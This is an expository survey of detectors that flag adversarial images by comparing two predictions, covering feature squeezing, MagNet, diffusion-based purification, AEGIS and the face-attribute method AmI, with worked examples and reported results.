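# Detecting adversarial examples by comparing two predictions: enhanced networks, extra attributes and running cost

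## How a disagreement between predictions can reveal an altered input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, reprint the best-known example, in which a network recognises a panda in a photograph but labels it a gibbon after an attacker adds a pattern too faint to notice. Attackers can also alter physical objects, for example by putting a few pieces of tape on a stop sign to confuse a car's sign recogniser.

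Some defences try to make the network itself harder to fool. Others leave the network unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs. A prediction-inconsistency detector is one of these. It compares the protected network's prediction for an input with the prediction of a modified version of that network or of another model, and flags the input when the two differ too much.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that make them

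A classifier takes an input x and returns a prediction vector, which contains one probability for each class. The probabilities sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the label, C(x). For example, a classifier with the classes cat, dog and ship might return (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for a photograph, so the label would be "cat".

*NIC*, a 2019 detection paper by Ma, Liu and colleagues, uses the standard definition of an adversarial example. Given an input x that the network classifies correctly, a second valid input x′ is adversarial if the network gives it a different label, C(x′) ≠ C(x), and the distance between x and x′ stays within a limit ε. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Researchers measure the distance in one of three ways. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance,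 and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. An L∞ limit of 8/255, a common choice, lets the brightness of every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 steps.

A handful of attacks recur throughout this literature:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) works out once, for each pixel, which direction increases the network's error, and moves every pixel by the same amount in that direction.
- BIM (basic iterative method) takes many small FGSM steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one.
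- PGD (projected gradient descent) does much the same from a random starting point.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, and has an L0, an L2 and an L∞ version.
- AutoAttack combines two self-tuning variants of PGD with two other attacks, one of which needs only the network's output scores.
- Patch attacks alter one visible region, such as a sticker or rectangle, as strongly as they like.

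These attacks differ a lot in strength and running time. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, timed them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. FGSM took 0.02 seconds per image and succeeded on 85% of images, while the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner took 225 seconds per image and succeeded on all of them.

What the attacker knows matters at least as much as the algorithm. A white-box attacker can see the protected network's design and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Knowing the network doesn't imply knowing the detector, and an attack designed around both is called an adaptive attack. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), counts adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack, but detection papers often use "white-box" to mean full knowledge of the network and none of the detector. Xu and colleagues ran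 their main tests under these conditions. Good results in such tests are weak evidence of how well a detector would resist an attacker who knows how it works. NIST reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and that a later group used adaptive attacks to circumvent 13 published defences.

### Correcting an input or rejecting it

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences into adversarial training, input purification and detection. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, and purification tries to clean the input before classification. Both aim to classify an altered input correctly, while a detector only has to reject it.

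Detecting altered inputs and refusing to classify them is attractive partly because methods for classifying them correctly are unreliable. *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best adversarially trained models struggle to reach 65% accuracy under strong attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Refusal is also useful in itself. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies back to base when it meets a suspicious image. They add that the operator of an online classifier could spot an attacker's failed attempts and cut off the account before one succeeds.

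In theory, refusing an altered input may not be much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier searches everything within ε/2 of a possibly altered input for a point that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. Such a point exists, because the unaltered original lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any accepted point is at most ε from the original, so a robust detector guarantees that the point's label is right. The search would take far too long to run in practice, but the proof is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust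 than any that existed. The most likely explanation is that most of those claims would fail against a stronger attack.

### Measuring a detector

A detector compares two predictions using an inconsistency score. One simple score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two predicted probabilities for each class. If the protected network returns (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the comparison version returns (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), the score is 0.60 + 0.57 + 0.03 = 1.20. Identical vectors score 0, and the maximum is 2. The detector flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold.

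Suppose five normal inputs score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 1.30, and four adversarial examples score 0.25, 1.20, 1.60 and 1.90. With the threshold at 1.0, the detector flags three of the four adversarial examples, a detection rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five normal inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes the false positive but cuts the detection rate to 50%.

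AUC (area under the curve) summarises detection performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the adversarial example scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUC is 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A detector with a high AUC can still be useless in practice, because attacks are usually rare. If ten of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector that catches all ten at a false positive rate of 5% will also raise about 500 false alarms. For this reason, *NeuroTrace*, a detection paper from April 2026, treats detection as a security problem in which low false positive rates are the important operating range, and reports results at those rates alongside the AUC.

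In deployment, the threshold normally comes from unaltered data alone. Han and colleagues suggest collecting scores on normal inputs and choosing the value that only a fixed share of them, such as 5%, exceed. For n calibration scores and a desired false positive rate α, Yun and colleagues sort the scores from low to high and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 1,000 normal inputs and a rate of 5%, that is the 951st score. The rule assumes that future normal inputs resemble the calibration set, so the real false positive rate may drift if the camera or the lighting changes.

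### Why a second prediction can differ

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. An attack moves an input across one of these boundaries. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that the definition of an adversarial example therefore depends on the boundaries of one particular classifier. Because the attacker has tuned the perturbation to that classifier's boundary, a version of the classifier with a slightly different boundary may still label the altered input correctly. A normal input usually lies well inside its region, where a small shift in the boundary doesn't change its label.

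*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) considers a simplified case with straight boundaries and an attack that moves the input exactly to the first model's boundary. If a second model has nearly the same boundary, the altered input lies almost on that one too, and comparing the two predictions doesn't reveal the attack. The further apart the boundaries are, the more the two models' responses differ.

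*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On average, an image had to move an L2 distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first. A perturbation a little longer than 1.64 may therefore fool one network and leave the other correct, but one of about 1.96 will typically fool both. This means an attacker who overshoots can be harder to catch by comparing predictions than one who makes the smallest possible change. Using an adversarially trained second network widened the gap to 0.63, still too little to stop an attack of length 5. These figures are averages for small networks on an easy task.

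This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that the two predictions agree on normal inputs, though they never agree perfectly. When Xu and colleagues smoothed CIFAR-10 images before classification, accuracy on normal images fell from 94.84% to 89.29%. Smoothing therefore changed the predicted label of at least one normal image in twenty, and a detector that compared only labels would have flagged all of these images.

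The second assumption is that the attack does not push both versions to the same wrong label. This is weaker than requiring the second version to resist the attack, because two different wrong answers are still a disagreement. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked five ImageNet networks in turn and tested the altered images on the other four. With strong distortion, those four classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly, but targeted attacks almost never made them predict the attacker's chosen label. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) relies on a similar effect. In its best pairs of models, an attack on one model also disturbed the other but left their outputs inconsistent.

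The assumption can still fail badly when the second network closely resembles the protected one. Han and colleagues used PGD to attack VGG19, a convolutional network (the older standard design for image recognition), and collected the CIFAR-10 images that it then mislabelled "airplane". ResNet34, another convolutional network with ordinary training, also gave "airplane" a high probability. An adversarially trained ResNet34 did not, and neither did two models of other kinds: a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. The contrast with the ImageNet result may come partly from the number of classes, since two models are more likely to make the same error with ten labels than with a thousand.

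An adaptive attacker tries to break the second assumption. Liu and colleagues got targeted labels to carry over to other networks by optimising one image against several networks at once. An attacker who knows the comparison version of the network can include it in that optimisation.

The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. A comparison version very similar to the protected network will agree with it on normal inputs but also make the same mistakes on adversarial ones. A very different version will share fewer of those mistakes, but unless it is accurate, it will also disagree on normal inputs. Much of the work in designing these detectors is finding a version whose predictions differ mainly on adversarial inputs.

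### Where the second prediction comes from and what it costs

In *NIC*, Ma and colleagues divided the leading detectors as of 2019 into three groups. Metric-based detectors look for unusual values in a statistic of the input or of the network's internal activity. Denoisers are networks trained to filter the attacker's changes out of an image. Prediction-inconsistency detectors compare predictions. The groups overlap. Ma and colleagues classify a system called MagNet as a denoiser, but Xu and colleagues describe it as close to their own method because it compares the prediction vectors of the original and filtered images.

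There are three ways to get the second prediction. The first is to change the input and run the same network again, as feature squeezing does with simplified copies of an image. The second is to change the network. AmI (2018) strengthens some neurons and weakens others, while an earlier method by Reuben Feinman and colleagues switched neurons off at random and checked whether the predictions scattered. The third is to add another model. Tian et al., in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, add a classifier designed to have a transformed decision boundary. Other detectors use an existing model.

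Each route needs something beyond the protected network, and these needs differ. The first is information that the original task never required, such as a stock of known adversarial examples or human labels. *NIC* criticizes AmI's enhanced network because it "requires human defined attributes", meaning features such as the nose or mouth that people have to name and mark. AmI's lead author, Guanhong Tao, also co-wrote *NIC*, so one of the method's inventors acknowledges this limitation.

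Detectors also need preparation before they can run, such as training a model, fitting extra parts or choosing settings. This preparation is hard to avoid altogether. Yun and colleagues compare the requirements of six earlier detectors and their own two scores, and all eight need some auxiliary fitting.

The third drawback is the extra computation required for every input. This can be measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of an input through a network. Comparing the protected network's prediction with that of a modified copy of the same size takes two passes instead of one, and comparing its predictions on the original image and three simplified versions takes four. An outside model may add much more computation than one extra pass if it is larger than the protected network, or almost none if the system was already running it for another purpose.

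## Feature squeezing: comparing an input with simplified copies

Feature squeezing reruns the protected network on simplified copies of an image. Xu and colleagues based it on the observation that images contain more detail than a classifier needs. A standard colour photograph allows about 16 million colours per pixel, but people find it hard to distinguish from a copy that allows only 4,096. An attacker can hide a perturbation in this extra detail. Removing the detail should barely affect the prediction for a normal image, but should often change the prediction for an adversarial one.

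### Three filters

The first filter reduces colour depth. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and to keep i bits the filter multiplies each value by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. With 4 bits, a value of 0.52 becomes 7.8, rounds to 8 and ends up as 8/15, or 0.533. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.55, it still rounds to 8 and the change disappears. Raising it to 0.57 gives 8.55, which rounds to 9 and ends up as 0.600, so the filter slightly enlarges the change. Colour reduction therefore works best against very small changes. MNIST digits are an exception, because they are mostly pure black and white and remain readable with a single bit per pixel. At that setting, a change of 0.30 has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80.

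Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values inside the window. If a window contains three dark grey pixels and one that an attacker has turned white, the median is dark grey and the white dot disappears. This makes smoothing useful against L0 attacks, which alter a few pixels drastically. Colour reduction can't undo such changes, because a pixel changed from black to white stays white after rounding.

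Non-local smoothing replaces each small patch of the image with the average of similar patches from a larger area. Noise tends to cancel out in the average, while edges and other repeated structures remain.

A stronger filter removes more of the perturbation but also does more damage to normal images. On CIFAR-10, reducing colour to 5 bits per channel lowered accuracy on normal images only slightly, from 94.84% to 94.55%, but the network then labelled only 21% of attacked images correctly. Median smoothing with a 2×2 window raised that figure to 77% but reduced accuracy on normal images more, as described in the previous section.

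The detector can work even when the filter doesn't restore the correct label. JSMA is an attack that alters a few influential pixels. On MNIST, reducing the JSMA images to one-bit colour restored the correct label for only about half of them, but it changed the prediction vector enough for the detector to catch every successful one.

### From filtered copies to a decision

The detector runs the original image and each filtered copy through the same network. It then computes the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the original's prediction vector and each copy's. If the network returns (0.90, 0.10, 0.00) for the original and (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) for the smoothed copy, the distance is 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.05 = 1.40.

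If the other two copies give distances of 0.30 and 0.85, the detector uses the largest of the three, 1.40, as the inconsistency score. Xu and colleagues chose the maximum because different filters undo different attacks, and the operator doesn't know which attack to expect. On a normal image, however, the maximum comes from whichever filter did the most damage, which can raise the false positive rate.

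The only training step is to choose a threshold, using normal images alone, that no more than 5% of them exceed. The thresholds ranged from 0.0029 on MNIST to 1.1402 on CIFAR-10. The filters barely change the predictions for normal digits, so even a tiny disagreement is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, a score of 1.14 means that 57% of the total probability has moved from some classes to others. An adversarial example that causes a smaller shift goes undetected, even if its predicted label changes.

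### The original results

Xu and colleagues applied up to eleven attacks to 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. They added an equal number of normal images, used half of the combined set to choose the threshold and measured performance on the other half. The attacks targeted the protected network and were not designed to evade the detector. The table gives the results for the best combination of filters on each dataset.

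| Dataset | Protected network | Filters | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7-layer convolutional network | 1-bit colour, 2×2 median | 98.15% | 3.98% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local | 84.53% | 4.93% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local | 85.94% | 8.33% | 94.24% |

These were good results for such a simple method in 2017, but the averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner, which makes small changes that the filters are good at removing. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each of these six. It caught only 21% of the FGSM examples and 55% of the BIM examples, although both attacks are older and cruder. Xu and colleagues were surprised, and suspected that the larger perturbations of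 FGSM and BIM were the reason.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold without adversarial examples, but they chose the filters partly by using them. They tried several combinations of filters and reported the one with the best detection across the attacks. An operator facing an unknown attack would have to choose filters without that information.

The detector flagged 20% to 25% of an attacker's failed attempts. That is well above the false positive rate, so the detector would probably expose someone who makes many attempts, but it would usually miss a single failed attempt.

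### What the extra passes buy

With three filters, the network runs four forward passes per image instead of one, and the filters themselves take some time. The four passes don't depend on each other, so hardware with spare capacity can process them together, but the amount of computation still roughly quadruples. The operator doesn't need a second network, human-defined attributes or access to the protected network's internal layers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes little work to prepare but may need more computation per input than a detector trained for the purpose.

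The benefit of extra passes depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 2×2 median smoothing alone detected 83.6% of adversarial examples, compared with 84.5% for all three filters. On ImageNet, smoothing alone detected 81.6%, and the other two filters added about four percentage points. On MNIST, adding smoothing to one-bit colour raised detection from 90.3% to 98.2%. An operator with limited compute could reasonably run only smoothing on images like those in CIFAR-10.

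False alarms are also a problem, and reducing them means missing more adversarial examples. When Xu and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 threshold until only 1.28% of normal images exceeded it, detection fell to 61.88%. On MNIST, detection fell to 78.75% at a false positive rate of 0.40%. If attacks are rare, an operator would use settings closer to these.

### Why strong attacks survive squeezing

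Later tests showed that the weak results on FGSM and BIM were part of a larger problem. In 2025, Han and colleagues retested feature squeezing on VGG19 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet, tuning its settings for best performance. Against PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255, its AUC was 83.84% on CIFAR-10 and 91.50% on ImageNet. When the limit was 8/255, the AUC fell to 56.76% on CIFAR-10 and 24.48% on ImageNet.

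An AUC of 24.48% is much worse than guessing. In about three out of four pairs of one normal and one adversarial image, the normal image had the higher inconsistency score. Han and colleagues explain that strong adversarial examples withstand squeezing better than normal images do. Reversing the detector so that it flags low scores wouldn't help, because the AUC would rise to 75.52% against the strong attack but fall from 91.50% to 8.50% against the weak one.

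The original measurements suggest how this can happen. BIM keeps taking steps after the label has changed. On ImageNet, the protected network's average confidence was 99.71% on BIM examples and 75.48% on normal images. The adversarial images therefore lay deep inside the wrong region, while many normal images lay near a boundary where a little blurring could change the prediction. PGD works in much the same way as BIM.

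The arithmetic of rounding supports the same conclusion. At 5 bits, the setting in the retest, neighbouring colour levels are 1/31 apart, or about 0.032. A change of 8/255 is about 0.031, so it moves nearly every affected pixel to the next level and survives the filter almost intact. A change of 1/255 moves only about one pixel in eight. The L∞ attacks in the original colour-image tests were all weaker than 8/255, changing a pixel by at most about 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and less on ImageNet.

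The method worked less well when the protected network was adversarially trained. Averaged over ten attack settings, its AUC was 63.80% on CIFAR-10 and 67.34% on ImageNet with adversarially trained networks, compared with 82.36% and 76.14% with normally trained ones. Han and colleagues note that adversarial training makes a network less overconfident, so its predictions change less when a filter alters the image, which leaves the detector a smaller difference to measure.

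Warren He and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that attackers who know about the filters can also defeat the detector. But Xu and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded on at most 1% of MNIST digits when it could change each pixel by no more than 0.3.

### Replacing the fixed filter

One response to these weaknesses is to keep the comparison and improve the filter. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) adjusts the filter to each image without any training. It measures an image's complexity by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. An image half black and half white has an entropy of 1, while one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8.

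Images with an entropy below 4 are reduced to two brightness levels, those between 4 and 5 to four, and those above 5 to six, followed by a smoothing filter. The detector then compares the labels predicted for the original and simplified images and flags the input if they differ, so it doesn't need an inconsistency score or a threshold for that score. Checking an image requires two forward passes and took less than a second.

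Liang and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.00% and a false positive rate of 2.13% over 21,673 adversarial examples and as many normal images. About 80% of these were MNIST digits, which the method handled better than ImageNet photographs, so the overall figures overstate its performance on photographs. Separating their counts by dataset gives a detection rate of 96% and a false positive rate of about 1% on digits, compared with 91% and about 7% on photographs. An adaptive attack succeeded on 67.37% of the digits they tested.

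*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaces the fixed filter with learned ones called autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images learns to reproduce what those images have in common, so it should reconstruct a normal image faithfully and make an adversarial one more like a normal image. One of MagNet's detectors measures how far the reconstruction is from the input. Another compares the protected network's predictions for the input and its reconstruction.

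Meng and Chen used the Jensen-Shannon divergence for this comparison. For prediction vectors P and Q with average M, the divergence is ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M). Here KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ), which measures how far P departs from M. Identical vectors score 0 and completely different ones score ln 2, or about 0.69. The two vectors in the worked example above score about 0.28.

Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, MagNet detected 95.61% of successful adversarial examples and feature squeezing detected 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing did better, detecting 61.88% to MagNet's 50.46%. MagNet's learned filter therefore did not guarantee better detection on colour images, and it required training an autoencoder on a whole dataset. At run time, comparing predictions takes a pass through the autoencoder and a second pass through the protected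 network.

Meng and Chen found that an attacker who knew MagNet's parameters could fool it every time by attacking the autoencoder and classifier together. To counter this, they trained several different autoencoders and picked one at random for each input, which raised classification accuracy under attack from 0 to 80%. This requires more training, and it only helps while the attacker can't predict which autoencoder will be used.

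An autoencoder trained to copy its input closely may also copy the perturbation. To avoid this, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, froze the protected network and trained the autoencoder to minimize the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the network's predictions for the original and the reconstruction. The reconstruction didn't have to resemble the original, and some reconstructions looked like noise to a person. They then used the same divergence as the inconsistency score.

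Vacanti and Van Looveren's MNIST results favour this approach, though they measure the accuracy of the whole defence rather than its detection rate. Under a strong FGSM attack, the unprotected classifier was 17.11% accurate. A defence with an ordinary autoencoder raised this to 96.10%, and one with the prediction-matching autoencoder raised it to 98.19%. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack, the two defences reached 98.87% and 99.28%. Vacanti and Van Looveren also report that their score still detected attacks by an attacker who knew the full defence. The attacker tried to make the classifier mislabel the reconstruction, however, rather than to make the two predictions agree.

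### Diffusion models as filters

The strongest learned filter in the 2025 retest was DiffPure, a purification method that adds random noise to an image to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in small steps. Han and colleagues turned it into a detector by measuring the L1 distance between the protected network's predictions before and after purification. The table compares its AUC with that of feature squeezing.

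| Dataset and training of the protected network | Squeezing, PGD 8/255 | Diffusion, PGD 8/255 | Squeezing, average | Diffusion, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 56.76% | 97.75% | 82.36% | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 58.22% | 74.55% | 63.80% | 71.26% |
| ImageNet, normal | 24.48% | 97.59% | 76.14% | 92.83% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 72.00% | 82.71% | 67.34% | 67.43% |

With normally trained networks, diffusion largely fixes the failure on strong attacks. On ImageNet, however, simple squeezing had a higher AUC than diffusion against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary (95.43% against 86.55%), and was slightly ahead on two black-box attacks. With adversarially trained networks, most of diffusion's advantage disappears because the networks' predictions hardly change in response to the filter. On ImageNet, the two methods' averages are then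 practically equal.

Diffusion also takes by far the most computation of these filters. Han and colleagues used existing diffusion models, so they did not have to train one, but an operator with unusual images might not find a suitable model. They also chose a different amount of noise for each protected network. They give no running times, but removing the noise takes many steps, and each step is a forward pass through a large network, so the computation per image is likely to be many times that of the four passes in feature squeezing.

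### More views and more measurements

Recent detectors extend the idea by making more copies and measuring more than one kind of disagreement. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, make ten altered views of each image with random flips, small warps, brightness changes, blur, masked areas and JPEG compression. They run the original and all ten views through a classifier, which takes eleven forward passes, and compute five numbers:

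- The flip score is the share of views whose label differs from the original's.
- Inconsistency is the share of views that disagree with the most common label among the views.
- Two similarity scores measure how stable the network's activity is, one in an early layer and one in a middle layer.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the predictions are on average.

Suppose the classifier labels the original "dog", and labels six of the ten views "cat", three "dog" and one "ship". The flip score is 0.7 and the inconsistency is 0.4. Feature squeezing would reduce the comparisons to one number, the maximum distance, while AEGIS passes all five numbers to a small classifier. That classifier picks one of six categories (clean images and five types of attack) and outputs the amount of evidence for its choice. Its uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence for any category, and falls to 6/30, or 0.2, when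 there are 24 units of evidence for one category and none for the others.

AEGIS also includes a separate network, trained on 100,000 adversarial images, that recognises the type of attack directly. It therefore loses one of the main advantages of feature squeezing, which can set its threshold without adversarial examples.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, AEGIS reached an average AUC of 91.8%. It scored 94.2% against PGD, 91.0% against patch attacks and 88.3% against geometric attacks, which rotate or distort the image. These results extend the original feature squeezing tests, which included no patch or geometric attacks. Removing the random views lowered the full system's AUC from 92.1% to 88.1%, which suggests that the ten extra passes they require added about four points. Removing the attack-recognition network caused a slightly larger drop.

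These results are hard to compare with the others in this section because Boughdiri and colleagues list the features of AEGIS and earlier detectors rather than running them on the same images. They also state that the final classifier was trained only on clean images, which is hard to reconcile with its ability to name five types of attack. They tested unfamiliar combinations of attacks and attacks made on other networks, but report no attack optimised against AEGIS as a whole. They have not measured its running time, even though they propose it for real-time use in vehicles and on small devices.

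## AmI: building an enhanced network from face attributes

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents AmI, a method for detecting adversarial examples in face recognition. Unlike feature squeezing, which changes the image, AmI changes the network. It copies the protected network, then strengthens the copy's neurons connected with the eyes, nose and mouth and weakens other neurons. Both networks then identify the person in the same photograph, and AmI flags the photograph if their predictions differ.

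The protected network was VGG-Face, a convolutional network that matches a photograph to one of 2,622 people. Its training dataset contains about 2.6 million images, according to *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016).

### Features that people can name

Tao and colleagues hypothesise that the network recognises a face in a normal photograph mainly from features people can name, such as eye colour or nose shape. They suggest that its wrong answer on an adversarial photograph comes from neurons that respond to patterns people can't perceive. Their example is a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher. After a Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, it looks unchanged to a person, but VGG-Face identifies it as the actor A.J. Buckley. The eyes, nose and mouth are almost identical in the two versions, so they conclude that the new answer can't depend on those features.

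This inference has a gap because the perturbation also covers the pixels of the nose, and a neuron that responds to noses may react to changes there that a person wouldn't notice. An attack could therefore change how the network represents the nose without visibly changing the nose.

Later research also weakened the first half of the hypothesis. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested how much a network can learn from patterns that people can't see. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a random class, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "ship", so the training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3%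 after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong label. The new network still reached 43.7%.

These invisible patterns are therefore useful for classifying normal images, and training a network only for accuracy favors using them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, we can't expect explanations of its predictions to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Their experiments used photographs of objects and animals, so they don't show how much VGG-Face depends on invisible patterns, but its training favored using them in the same way.

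In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result and found that it explains only some adversarial examples. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial example for the original also shifted the copies' predictions. If it did, the attack had probably used patterns in the data that all the copies had learned. Otherwise, it had exploited an "adversarial bug", a blind spot specific to the original network's parameters. On CIFAR-10, many of the successful examples from weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used patterns in the data.

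Bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built examples designed not to fool the copies, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. About 86% returned to the correct label, while ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. They did not test AmI, but their results suggest that a modified copy of a network should expose bugs more easily than it exposes attacks that use patterns shared with normal images. Weakening those shared patterns enough to undo an attack may also change the network's answer for a normal image.

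A bird-recognition example in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) counts against the second half of the hypothesis. Given a photograph of a painted bunting, a model predicts the attributes "red belly" and "blue head". After an attack aimed only at the classifier, it predicts "white belly" and "white head", which fit the wrong answer, herring gull. This model predicts attributes, whereas AmI uses selected neurons, but an attack can evidently change which nameable attributes a network detects.

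AmI could still work if the hypothesis is only roughly true. The named features must be enough to preserve the answer for most normal faces, and most attacks must depend heavily enough on other neurons for the answer to change.

### Finding the neurons for each attribute

Tao and colleagues call the neurons tied to an attribute its witnesses. To find witnesses, they first use the dlib software toolkit to outline the shapes in a face. A person then marks which outlines are the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. An attribute-recognition network could have done this, but they preferred human labels because the network's errors might have made it hard to tell whether the idea worked.

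AmI then makes two sets of edited images. For the nose, attribute substitution puts other people's noses on the original face, while attribute preservation puts the original nose on other people's faces. AmI runs all of these images through VGG-Face and records how much each neuron's value differs from its value on the original photograph. The value of a witness neuron for the nose should change a lot in the first set and little in the second.

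A neuron passes the substitution test if its change is above the median for its layer, and the preservation test if its change is at or below the median. The table shows an example with a made-up layer of six neurons.

| Neuron | Change with a new nose | Change with the same nose on a new face | Passes substitution (median 0.40) | Passes preservation (median 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
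| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| D | 0.2 | 0.7 | no | no |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | no | yes |
| F | 0.0 | 0.1 | no | yes |

Only neuron A is a witness. Neurons B and C respond to the nose but also to other parts of the face, perhaps because they detect skin tone. Neurons E and F hardly respond to anything, so their stability isn't evidence that they're linked to the nose.

Tao and colleagues want a neuron to change if and only if the attribute changes. Substitution tests whether changing the attribute changes the neuron. The converse, that the neuron changes only if the attribute does, is hard to test directly because nobody can set a neuron to a new value and see which nose results. Preservation tests an equivalent claim, that the neuron stays the same when the attribute does.

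One photograph could give misleading results, so Tao and colleagues repeat the substitution test on 10 training images and take a majority vote. The witnesses are the neurons that pass both tests. A reviewer asked why they used only 10 images and how consistent the witnesses were across images. Tao and colleagues answered only that 10 were enough in practice.

AmI swaps attributes between people because covering the nose with a black or white rectangle worked poorly. Covering the nose reveals which neurons respond to the presence of a nose, but everyone has one, so its presence doesn't help identify a person. Swapping reveals which neurons respond to the differences between noses.

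Because the cut-off is the median, about half of a layer's neurons pass each test whatever the attribute is, so even a meaningless attribute, such as a patch of background, could produce witnesses. Finding witnesses for the nose is therefore not evidence that the network relies on noses.

### How many witnesses there are and how good they are

If the two tests were independent, about a quarter of the neurons in a layer would pass both, or 128 out of 512. But no attribute had more than 19 witnesses in any layer. The majority vote may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that neurons sensitive to a new nose are often sensitive to a new face too, as B and C are in the example.

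Across the layers that Tao and colleagues examined, there are 72 witnesses for the left eye, 58 for the right eye, 72 for the nose and 104 for the mouth. Some neurons are witnesses for several attributes, so at most 306 of the 13,888 neurons in these layers are witnesses. Tao and colleagues count each filter in a convolutional layer as one neuron. AmI therefore strengthens about 2% of these neurons and may weaken any of the rest.

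The two eye attributes share 25 witnesses, and five neurons are witnesses for all four attributes. Even with limited overlap among these attributes, a nose witness could still respond to something nobody tested, such as the hairline or the lighting. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes how networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which forces the representations to overlap and interfere. If VGG-Face does this, strengthening a nose witness will also strengthen other concepts that use the same neuron.

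To check the witnesses, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide from the witnesses' values alone whether an image contained the attribute. They used 2,000 training images and 400 test images. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the face descriptor, a late layer of 4,096 neurons that other researchers use to summarize a face. On images from the VGG Face dataset, accuracy was between 93.5% and 99.0% with the witnesses and between 83.0% and 95.5% with the descriptor. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, which contains different people, the witnesses still gave higher accuracy for all four attributes, but their lead on the right eye shrank to one percentage point (84.5% against 83.5%).

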